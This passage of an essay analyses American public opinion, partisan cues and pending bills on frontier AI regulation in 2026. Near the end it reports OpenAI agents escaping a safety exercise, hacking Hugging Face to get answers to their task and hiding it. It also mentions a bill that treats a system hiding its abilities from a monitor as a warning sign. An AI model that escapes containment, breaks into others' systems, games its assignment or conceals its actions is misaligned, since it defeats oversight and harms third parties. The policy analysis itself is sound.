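Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that a dangerous machine should have no off switch, because the question mentions a benefit without the drawbacks and makes one answer sound irresponsible. Asking about "safety" has much the same effect, because people can approve of the word without any particular rule in mind.

Many people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. In the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 per cent did. They asked another group whether they agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57 per cent did. The two results can't both describe what most Americans believed, and a pollster with a view on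 crime could have published whichever one supported it.

A fairer question offers two respectable answers, as Fox's did, or presents the opposing arguments first. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has taken the second approach in its in-depth surveys, which brief respondents on the topic and ask them to evaluate arguments for and against a proposal before giving their verdict. Support that remains after people read a decent opposing argument deserves more trust than support for a slogan, though a few paragraphs in a survey are a much milder test than months of hostile advertising.

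The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) drew on those earlier results. Its surveys reached over 40,000 people in 11 competitive states, 28 competitive congressional districts and the country as a whole. They covered 14 topics, including AI. On every topic, most of the policies had majority support from both parties in every place surveyed. Nationally, majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies.

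The surveys are good evidence that agreement on certain AI policies lasts and isn't confined to safe Democratic or Republican areas. But the researchers chose these policies because both parties had supported them before, so the surveys don't show how often the parties would agree on AI policies picked at random. The participants also came from online panels that people sign up for, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded.

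Another of the program's findings suggests that describing a policy in detail can raise support for it as well as lower it. In February 2026, 81 per cent of Republicans and 79 per cent of Democrats favoured nuclear arms treaties with Russia that limit both countries' weapons and require extensive inspections. Three months later, most Republicans told Fox that America should act independently on AI. Nuclear weapons and AI differ, so the comparison proves little, but a Republican might well dislike "coordinating with other countries" and still accept a treaty that restricts a rival and lets inspectors verify compliance.

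Mentioning China could therefore lower support for limits on AI if the wording is "even if China doesn't do the same", which sounds like surrender, or raise it if the wording is "if China does the same", which sounds like a bargain. A pollster could test this by randomly assigning each half of the sample one version. People often see reasons both for and against limits. Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican from Virginia, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centres help to keep the United States competitive with other nations, but also that he worried about how much electricity they use. His answer to a poll question may depend on which of these it reminds him of.

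### A choice experiment in seven countries

Researchers can also avoid easy agreement by making people choose between proposals that each have some merit. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents first rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". The average was well above the midpoint in every country, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. But people find it easy to agree with statements like this.

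The *conjoint experiment* that followed was more demanding. In this method, researchers show people pairs of invented proposals and work out what they value from the ones they pick. Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two versions:

- its aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
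- it would apply at either the national or the international level

A participant might have to choose between a safety rule written by technology firms and an innovation rule written by a government. Someone who cares about safety and distrusts companies has to give up one preference, so her choice shows which matters more to her. Each person made nine such choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and read a short text on benefits and risks before each set. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could compare how often people picked safety proposals and innovation proposals, regardless of their other features.

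Safety had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. They picked proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent of the time. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

Those percentages understate the preference a little. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so people couldn't choose between aims. When the aims differed, safety won roughly 60 per cent of the time. That is still well below the 80 per cent of American voters who put protecting the public first when Fox asked directly. The two surveys used different wording and asked different groups of people, and Americans had one of the stronger preferences for safety among the seven countries. Even so, 60 per cent seems a more realistic guide to how people choose when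 safety is combined with other things they like or dislike.

Support for regulation depended on how risky people thought AI was, not on whether they were left-wing or right-wing. Their choices between proposals didn't depend on their politics either, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that left-leaning people would be keener on government control. This is encouraging for the argument from shared humanity, because people in different parties can share a perception of danger, whereas they usually don't share a general taste for regulation.

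But the researchers measured ideology by asking about income equality, public and private ownership, and the government's responsibilities, not about party. An American can have middling views on all three and still detest the other party. So the study shows that, in late 2025, AI regulation had not become part of the old economic dispute between left and right. Partisans might still divide over it for other reasons.

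In an earlier German survey, by contrast, support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023. They grouped people by how they intended to vote and used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict others. The two studies may disagree because voting intention is a closer measure of party than views on ownership are. Two and a half years of rapid progress in AI also separate them.

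In the seven-country study, even the less popular features, such as rules written by technology firms, had average ratings above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign of broad support for regulation regardless of the details. It may also mean that many people approve of almost anything described as regulation.

### What counted in November 2026

In one exit poll from the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But in an October NBC News poll, discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3 per cent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country.

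A voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. In CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a pre-election AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI.

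Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents cited environmental damage, the most common reason, and 15 per cent cited quality of life, including noise. Only 10 per cent mentioned higher utility bills, which is hard to reconcile with Reason's view that electricity prices are voters' main objection. Another 13 per cent distrusted AI or the companies behind it. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is about as close as the quoted answers come to mentioning superintelligence.

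Voters also had a chance to act on these views in 41 local ballot measures, most of them to ban, pause or restrict data centres. Nearly all passed. These votes are better evidence than any poll because they had consequences. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone who fears for the local river can both vote against a data centre, and a campaign may welcome both. The alliance could be short-lived, though, because a company could satisfy the second voter by recycling its water and paying for its own power station, without addressing the first voter's fear.

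It is less clear that the issue changed anyone's choice of candidate. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted largely for Republicans. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have influenced their choice, or opposition may have gone along with a dislike of Trump that those controls didn't capture. Reason notes that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, possibly because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

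Agreement among voters can have a drawback, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose 800 of a district's 1,000 voters want AI companies to hold a licence, 200 don't, and 5 per cent of each group will vote on that issue alone. If one candidate supports licensing and her rival opposes it, 40 voters choose her for that reason and 10 choose him. If half of the 40 and half of the 10 would have voted that way anyway, she gains 20 votes from him and loses 5 to him, which improves her margin by 30 votes, or three percentage points. That could decide a close race. But if her rival sees the same poll and also supports licensing, she gains nothing. The more completely voters agree, the less either party can gain by siding with them, and the easier it is for both to promise a law and then work on something else.

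### Who would pay for it

Voting down a data centre is a poor test of whether people will make a sacrifice. The town may lose tax revenue and some construction work, but residents who expect noise, dry wells and higher bills think they are protecting themselves.

If a limit on superintelligence worked, nobody would see its main benefit, because the disaster it prevented would never happen. The limit might also make software more expensive, slow economic growth or delay cures. Delayed cures would be the hardest of these to argue about, and opponents of a limit would have good reason to raise them. Of the seven areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about, medical research was the only one in which a majority, 57 per cent, expected AI to have a positive effect.

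Fox's question about innovation comes closer to a trade-off than the one about off switches, but "innovation" is so abstract that most people can give it up without noticing. A better question would be whether people would still want companies to wait for controllable systems if waiting added $200 a year to their household's costs or delayed a cancer treatment by two years. Support would probably fall in both parties. If it fell much further in one of them, a measure that looked bipartisan in June 2026 could become partisan as soon as somebody estimated the expense or delay it would cause.

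## How party leaders turn a shared concern into a partisan one

In the late 1990s, a little under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Ten years later, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so but only about two-fifths of Republicans did, even though both had lived through the same weather and could read the same science. Their present agreement about AI could break down in the same way, because whether people see a common danger depends partly on who tells them about it.

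### From a leader's speech to a party badge

A shared concern usually starts to become partisan when leaders take opposed positions. In December 2025, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives, avoided taking a stance on a Republican effort to block state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. In September 2026 he demanded immediate and decisive action from Congress. A day later, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI laboratories "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports.

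Journalists then report the disagreement as a contest between parties. Supporters who follow politics closely learn their party's position, and many adopt it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains this as a way to save effort on questions most people can't judge themselves. A voter who can't assess a climate model can still recognise the leaders she usually agrees with. Following them serves her well if they have studied the subject and share her values, but badly if they took their position for some other reason.

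Eventually people treat the position as a sign of party membership. A Republican who worries about the climate, or a Democrat who doesn't, has to explain herself to her friends, and a politician who breaks with the party may face a primary challenger. Fewer dissenters speak up, so voters hear less disagreement from their own side.

Polls can miss the early stages of a partisan split. Suppose 60 per cent of each party wants the government to license the most powerful AI systems, including 60 per cent of those who follow politics closely, who make up 30 per cent of each party. If support rises by 20 points among attentive Democrats and falls by 20 among attentive Republicans, overall support becomes 66 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans, a gap of 12 points. But the gap is 40 points among attentive voters, who are the most likely to vote in primaries and telephone their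 representatives.

A cue can also repel people. A Republican who has never heard her own leaders discuss a treaty may decide it is bad because a Democrat she dislikes strongly supports it. This *backlash* can make an issue partisan even if only one party's leaders talk about it.

Party cues may have weaker effects in daily life than in many laboratory studies. PoliSciData summarises experiments in which 12,177 Americans read articles based on real news. Party cues had mostly modest effects on their opinions, smaller than in earlier experiments with artificial or very simple cues. But outside an experiment, a cue may be repeated every week for ten years.

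### What happened with climate change

Many accounts of Republican doubts about climate change focus on conservative media and industry-funded sceptics. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked at Democratic politicians as well. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a yearly measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and a quarterly one from 2001. They used a computer program to measure possible causes of this scepticism in news coverage, including statements from each party's leaders, and compared how the two changed over time.

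Cues from party leaders were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, and the link was clearest for cues from Democrats. Because a shared cause could explain this link, the researchers also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, recruited through a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiment provided further evidence that the cues themselves change opinions.

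The order of events in US climate politics fits this explanation. In 1988, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The issue then became closely associated with Al Gore, Bill Clinton's vice-president, who helped to negotiate the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997, lost the 2000 presidential election and starred in a documentary about global warming in 2006. An article from the Breakthrough Institute argues that most of the warnings Republicans heard came from politicians they already opposed, and that coverage even in mainstream conservative outlets was more mixed than people remember. On this account, Gore's speeches may have persuaded Democrats while putting off Republicans.

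*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares climate science and evolution, both of which many American conservatives reject. How much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians seldom discuss. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should have made little difference to their views on either subject. Evolution also has a much older source of opposition in religion, so an issue can divide people without any help from party leaders.

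AI resembles climate change in several ways: few voters can assess the danger for themselves, the worst of it lies in the future, and limits would impose costs on a large industry while a foreign rival might carry on without them. In September 2026, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, likened them to what he calls the "Global Warming Scam", and accused Democrats of promoting them, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. A Republican who knew nothing about superintelligence but had firm views on climate change could now take the same view of AI.

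No Democratic leader is as closely identified with warnings about AI as Al Gore was with warnings about climate change. The people warning about AI include Bannon, and Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* notes that Trump was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who wanted more government oversight of their own industry. Oil companies' chief executives did not warn in the 1990s that their product might destroy humanity. A Republican is less likely to reject a warning as Democratic propaganda if it comes from Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections and has been one of Trump's best-known backers.

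Climate scientists reached a broad consensus, but AI researchers have not, so a politician who dismisses the danger of superintelligence can find respectable experts to quote. AI also changes much faster than the climate. A serious accident might change opinions before the parties settled their positions, or leaders might take sides within days of it.

### When the bill itself divides people

An issue can become partisan through its connection to older disputes as well as through leaders' speeches. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied early AI laws in American states and found that legislators often divided when a bill touched on an older quarrel.

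In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased, and some Republicans replied that no such bias existed. The sponsor, also a Republican, then talked about transparency instead. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept the public's right to inspect it, and passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, had lobbied for the bill.

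In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make companies tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a proposal to make some companies report applicants' race lost the support of a small group of Republicans, though it contained no penalties. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after insurance associations and civil rights groups took opposing sides. The next year, some Republicans voted for a bill restricting facial recognition, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics had testified for the facial recognition bill, while none had testified on the insurance bill.

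Jacobson and her colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About two-thirds thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. The researchers therefore suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it was light and implied approval of the technology, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards tougher regulation. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted replied. All four case studies also cover bills that passed, so they leave out the bills that partisanship killed.

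Superintelligence is a new problem, so a campaigner can discuss loss of control without mentioning race, policing or immigration, much as the sponsor in Idaho learned to do. Trump did the reverse by comparing AI with climate change, which tied it to one of the most partisan issues in the country.

### Is it happening to AI?

The clearest change is in whom people trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, under President Biden, with answers from February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

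| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The parties almost exactly swapped positions on confidence in the government. In the party out of power, 70 per cent lacked confidence in 2024 and 74 per cent in 2026. In the president's party, the figures were 54 and 61 per cent. Which party holds the White House could therefore explain nearly all of the reversal, along with a small general loss of confidence. Pew's 2025 figures, reported by The Washington Times (2026), also fit this explanation. That year, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust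 in the country to regulate AI well.

Party loyalty could explain the shift, but so could policy. The Trump administration reversed earlier federal oversight of AI, so a Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to expect less from it. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and the figures changed places again, both explanations would still be possible. Either way, the shift shows little about whether Republicans and Democrats want AI regulated and more about who they would allow to regulate it.

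The figures for companies are more worrying for anyone who hopes the issue will stay bipartisan, because no election changed who runs the companies. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Forty-four per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats.

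Anthropic is a difficult case for the theory that voters just follow their leaders. Early in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Yet its reputation scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point. Many Republicans may not have noticed the quarrel or cared about it. Or Anthropic may have lost the extra goodwill that Republicans now show most AI companies, in which case the quarrel had a partisan effect despite the small gap. The poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare.

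Republicans could also think better of OpenAI than they used to and still want it regulated, for example by having inspectors in its laboratories.

Trump's hoax posts of 14 September 2026 should provide a sharper test, since a president can hardly send a plainer signal. Pollsters had found agreement before them. In a 2025 survey described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In June 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

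In an AP-NORC poll published about three weeks after the posts, roughly three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most people in both parties still thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Taken at face value, these results show that the parties disagreed more about speed than about control, and that Trump had not talked his voters out of wanting control by calling the danger imaginary.

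The gap of about 25 points over speed is larger than most of the earlier gaps, but the questions differ too much to show that the posts widened it. The parties may always have been divided over speed, because slowing down raises the subject of China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll published two days after the posts, so most of the answers were probably collected before the posts appeared. Although 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

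A pollster could learn more by repeating an old question word for word, or by telling a random half of the sample that Trump opposes a licensing rule and Jeffries supports it. In Myrick's experiment, attributing a warning about China to Trump doubled the gap between the parties, which suggests that naming the leaders would change people's answers.

Voters also seem less sure which party to trust on AI than on climate change. In early 2026, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 per cent Republicans, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*. A week after the hoax posts, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats, but few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage.

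### Divisions inside each party

Republicans disagree with each other about AI at least as openly as they disagree with Democrats. House leaders such as Steve Scalise have supported broad limits on states' power to regulate AI, and the party's donors include some of the largest investors in AI. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri are on the other side. Hawley's proposed GUARD Act would restrict AI companions for children. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that works to strengthen marriage and family life, told NPR that Republican states like Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding AI companies to account while Congress did little.

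Republican voters give the populists some support. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported on Trump voters' doubts about his AI agenda. It quoted Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI plan, as saying that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed almost 6,200 people, concentrating on five Republican states and Michigan, and found that most wanted robust rules and penalties for AI companies that cause harm. The institute campaigns on the issue, so its wording may have encouraged these answers.

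Democrats are divided too, though more quietly. Some want strict rules on developers, while others worry about driving away an industry with many Democratic employees and donors. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the centre-left technology group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR about "a creep of blue state laws" on AI and wanted mostly federal regulation. Democratic voters may support state regulation more firmly than their leaders do. In the December 2025 poll commissioned by the campaign group Demand Progress and reported by Common Dreams, 61 per cent of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states regulating AI. Jeffries had not yet taken a position, so his later call for action may have followed opinion in his party as much as shaped it.

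Political scientists call a division *cross-cutting* when it splits the members of each party instead of separating one party from the other. Such a division makes unusual coalitions possible, such as the one between Sanders and Bannon. It also keeps an issue from becoming a mark of party membership, because a Republican who hears Trump and Bannon contradict each other has to choose between them.

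Party leaders decide most of what comes to a vote, and they dislike questions that split their own side. Suppose the majority party in the House has 225 members, with 95 for an AI bill and 130 against, and the minority has 210, with 140 for and 70 against. The bill has 235 supporters and needs 218. A Speaker who allowed the vote would be helping the other party defeat most of his own members, so he has a strong reason to leave it off the calendar. The minority leader may not push hard for a vote if he expects to be Speaker soon and would rather pass his own bill. Leaders of both parties greeted bipartisan proposals on AI with what NPR called a shrug.

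Leaders can end this kind of stalemate by settling the argument within their party. They would then find it easier to act, and the issue would become more partisan.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily to influence AI regulation in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz back Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation in place of varying state laws. Public First wants stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) examined the records.

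| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The industry's success rate was higher, at 85 per cent against 59 per cent, but Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Several of its riskier choices lost, including the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, on whom it had spent more than $4.1 million.

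The network's best-known success was in a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First had spent $15 million to help him, so money alone did not decide the race. The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would give no more.

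Most of the money went into primaries, where candidates are less familiar and advertising can do more. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general elections. Money can also influence legislation without changing any votes if legislators avoid the subject for fear of attracting an opponent like the one Bores faced, but nobody can count the bills that members of Congress decided not to write.

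Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Industry money makes a clean party split less likely, because Leading the Future seeks allies in both parties. In June, its three largest beneficiaries were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*, which describes a website that tracks the donations. Publicizing the donations might affect voters as well as candidates. In three survey experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party's endorsement much less if they also learned that lobbyists or donors were behind it. A Republican who connects her party's opposition to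 AI rules with Andreessen's money may be less inclined to adopt that position. Opponents of regulation can use the same tactic against Public First, since much of its money also comes from an AI company.

### After the Democratic victory

The Democrats' large gains in November 2026 included House seats for Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote sweeping AI laws in California and Colorado. Public First had less success with Republicans, several of whom lost despite its support, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, probably because it was a terrible year for Republicans generally. Supporters of regulation in the new Congress will therefore be more heavily Democratic than the voters who agree with them.

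In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that Democrats now have much less need to compromise and could pass mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models early in 2027. He wrote the day after the election, when he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most laws require, and Trump could veto the result. Hashim expects the defeat to make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and thinks Trump might sign a bill he would once have refused.

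Democrats will in any case be more prominent, because reporters go to the people who run committees and schedule votes. Republicans will then hear more about AI from politicians they dislike, a pattern that Merkley and Stecula linked to the growth of climate scepticism. Even a moderate bill could have this effect if Democrats presented it as a victory over Trump.

AI regulation will probably look more like a Democratic cause over the next year, but it is still less partisan than climate change. Most Republican voters still want AI kept under human control, and some well-known Republicans publicly agree. If Hawley sponsored an AI bill and Trump signed it, Republican voters would see their own leaders supporting it, even if they disliked the Democrats who voted for it.

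## Why agreement on the danger does not settle the remedy

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment of a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026) did not play down the attack for its conservative readers, but suggested that the bill might turn out to be "bloated leftism".

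Under Premise 4, people who see a common threat can agree on a remedy, but a remedy involves several decisions. People who agree that AI could escape control still have to choose an aim, such as keeping it controllable or never building it. They also have to choose a method, such as an audit, an off switch or a ban, and someone to carry it out. A Republican and a Democrat might both want an inspector who can halt a training run, but each might object to the other party's president appointing that inspector.

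### Four bills and four departments

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on the most capable AI systems. None of the four below has become law. Any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Who would wield it | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Government testing | Department of Energy | Government tests can find dangers that companies miss or hide |
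| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans, audits and emergency suspensions | Department of Commerce and licensed private assessors | Companies can manage the danger if outsiders check their work |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | A working way to shut systems down | Department of Homeland Security | People will notice trouble while they can still stop the system |
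| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No safeguard now available justifies building a superintelligence |

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers set during training). Those that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

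Critics have made the bill sound stricter than it is. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* says the bill requires approval before release, and quotes Dean Ball, who calls it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Another article in the magazine, *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, claims that the department could nationalise a system it considered too risky. But the bill doesn't set a standard that a system must pass, and it only requires the department to develop options for nationalisation. Ball's worry is still reasonable, because a slow or hostile department could turn compulsory testing into a veto in practice. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* recorded no action on the bill after its referral to committee.

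Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its requirements increase with a company's size:

- Every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained a model above the threshold, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.
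- One with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
- One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably kill everyone could accept that test in principle but distrust any assessor who claimed a system had passed it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other official, including the president, could halt a model on those grounds.

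*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that regulators could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If engineers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The bill would require companies that sell access to very expensive AI systems to be able to shut them down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows an order only after a listed incident has occurred. The list includes ten deaths or $100 million of damage, as well as some earlier warning signs, such as a system hiding its abilities from a monitor. Lieu plans to push for the bill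 in the new Congress.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than the other bills. Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas announced it on 3 September and had narrowed their description of what it would ban by the time they introduced it on 23 September. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. The later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

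The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw leading models already in use, because one trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors themselves say current models can automate it. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to stop future systems but keep present ones. The sponsors may not mind, since they want to pause advanced AI.

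Even the word "superintelligence" can mean different things to different politicians. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that America would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have meant AI in general, since he had just told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

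### One escape under four laws

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the four bills differ, assuming the agents ran on a model large enough for all of them to cover.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a loss of control, and the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended the model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the agents escaped from a safety exercise, though the government could argue that the test ended when they got out. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme might have revealed the danger earlier, but their bill restricts only the release of a model outside the company, so OpenAI could still have run the exercise. Sanders and Casar's bill would have made it illegal to have a model that could break into secure systems.

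People who found the attack equally alarming could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI should have filed a form or lost its right to exist.

Someone who supports one bill may also support others. A senator who wants a ban could vote for off switches and audits as first steps, unless she feared that a weak law would make the public think the problem was solved. A senator who thinks companies can manage the danger has less reason to support a ban, because it would give up benefits she expects to get safely. Compromise will therefore probably be easier on the milder measures, which the people most worried about extinction consider inadequate.

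### Preemption

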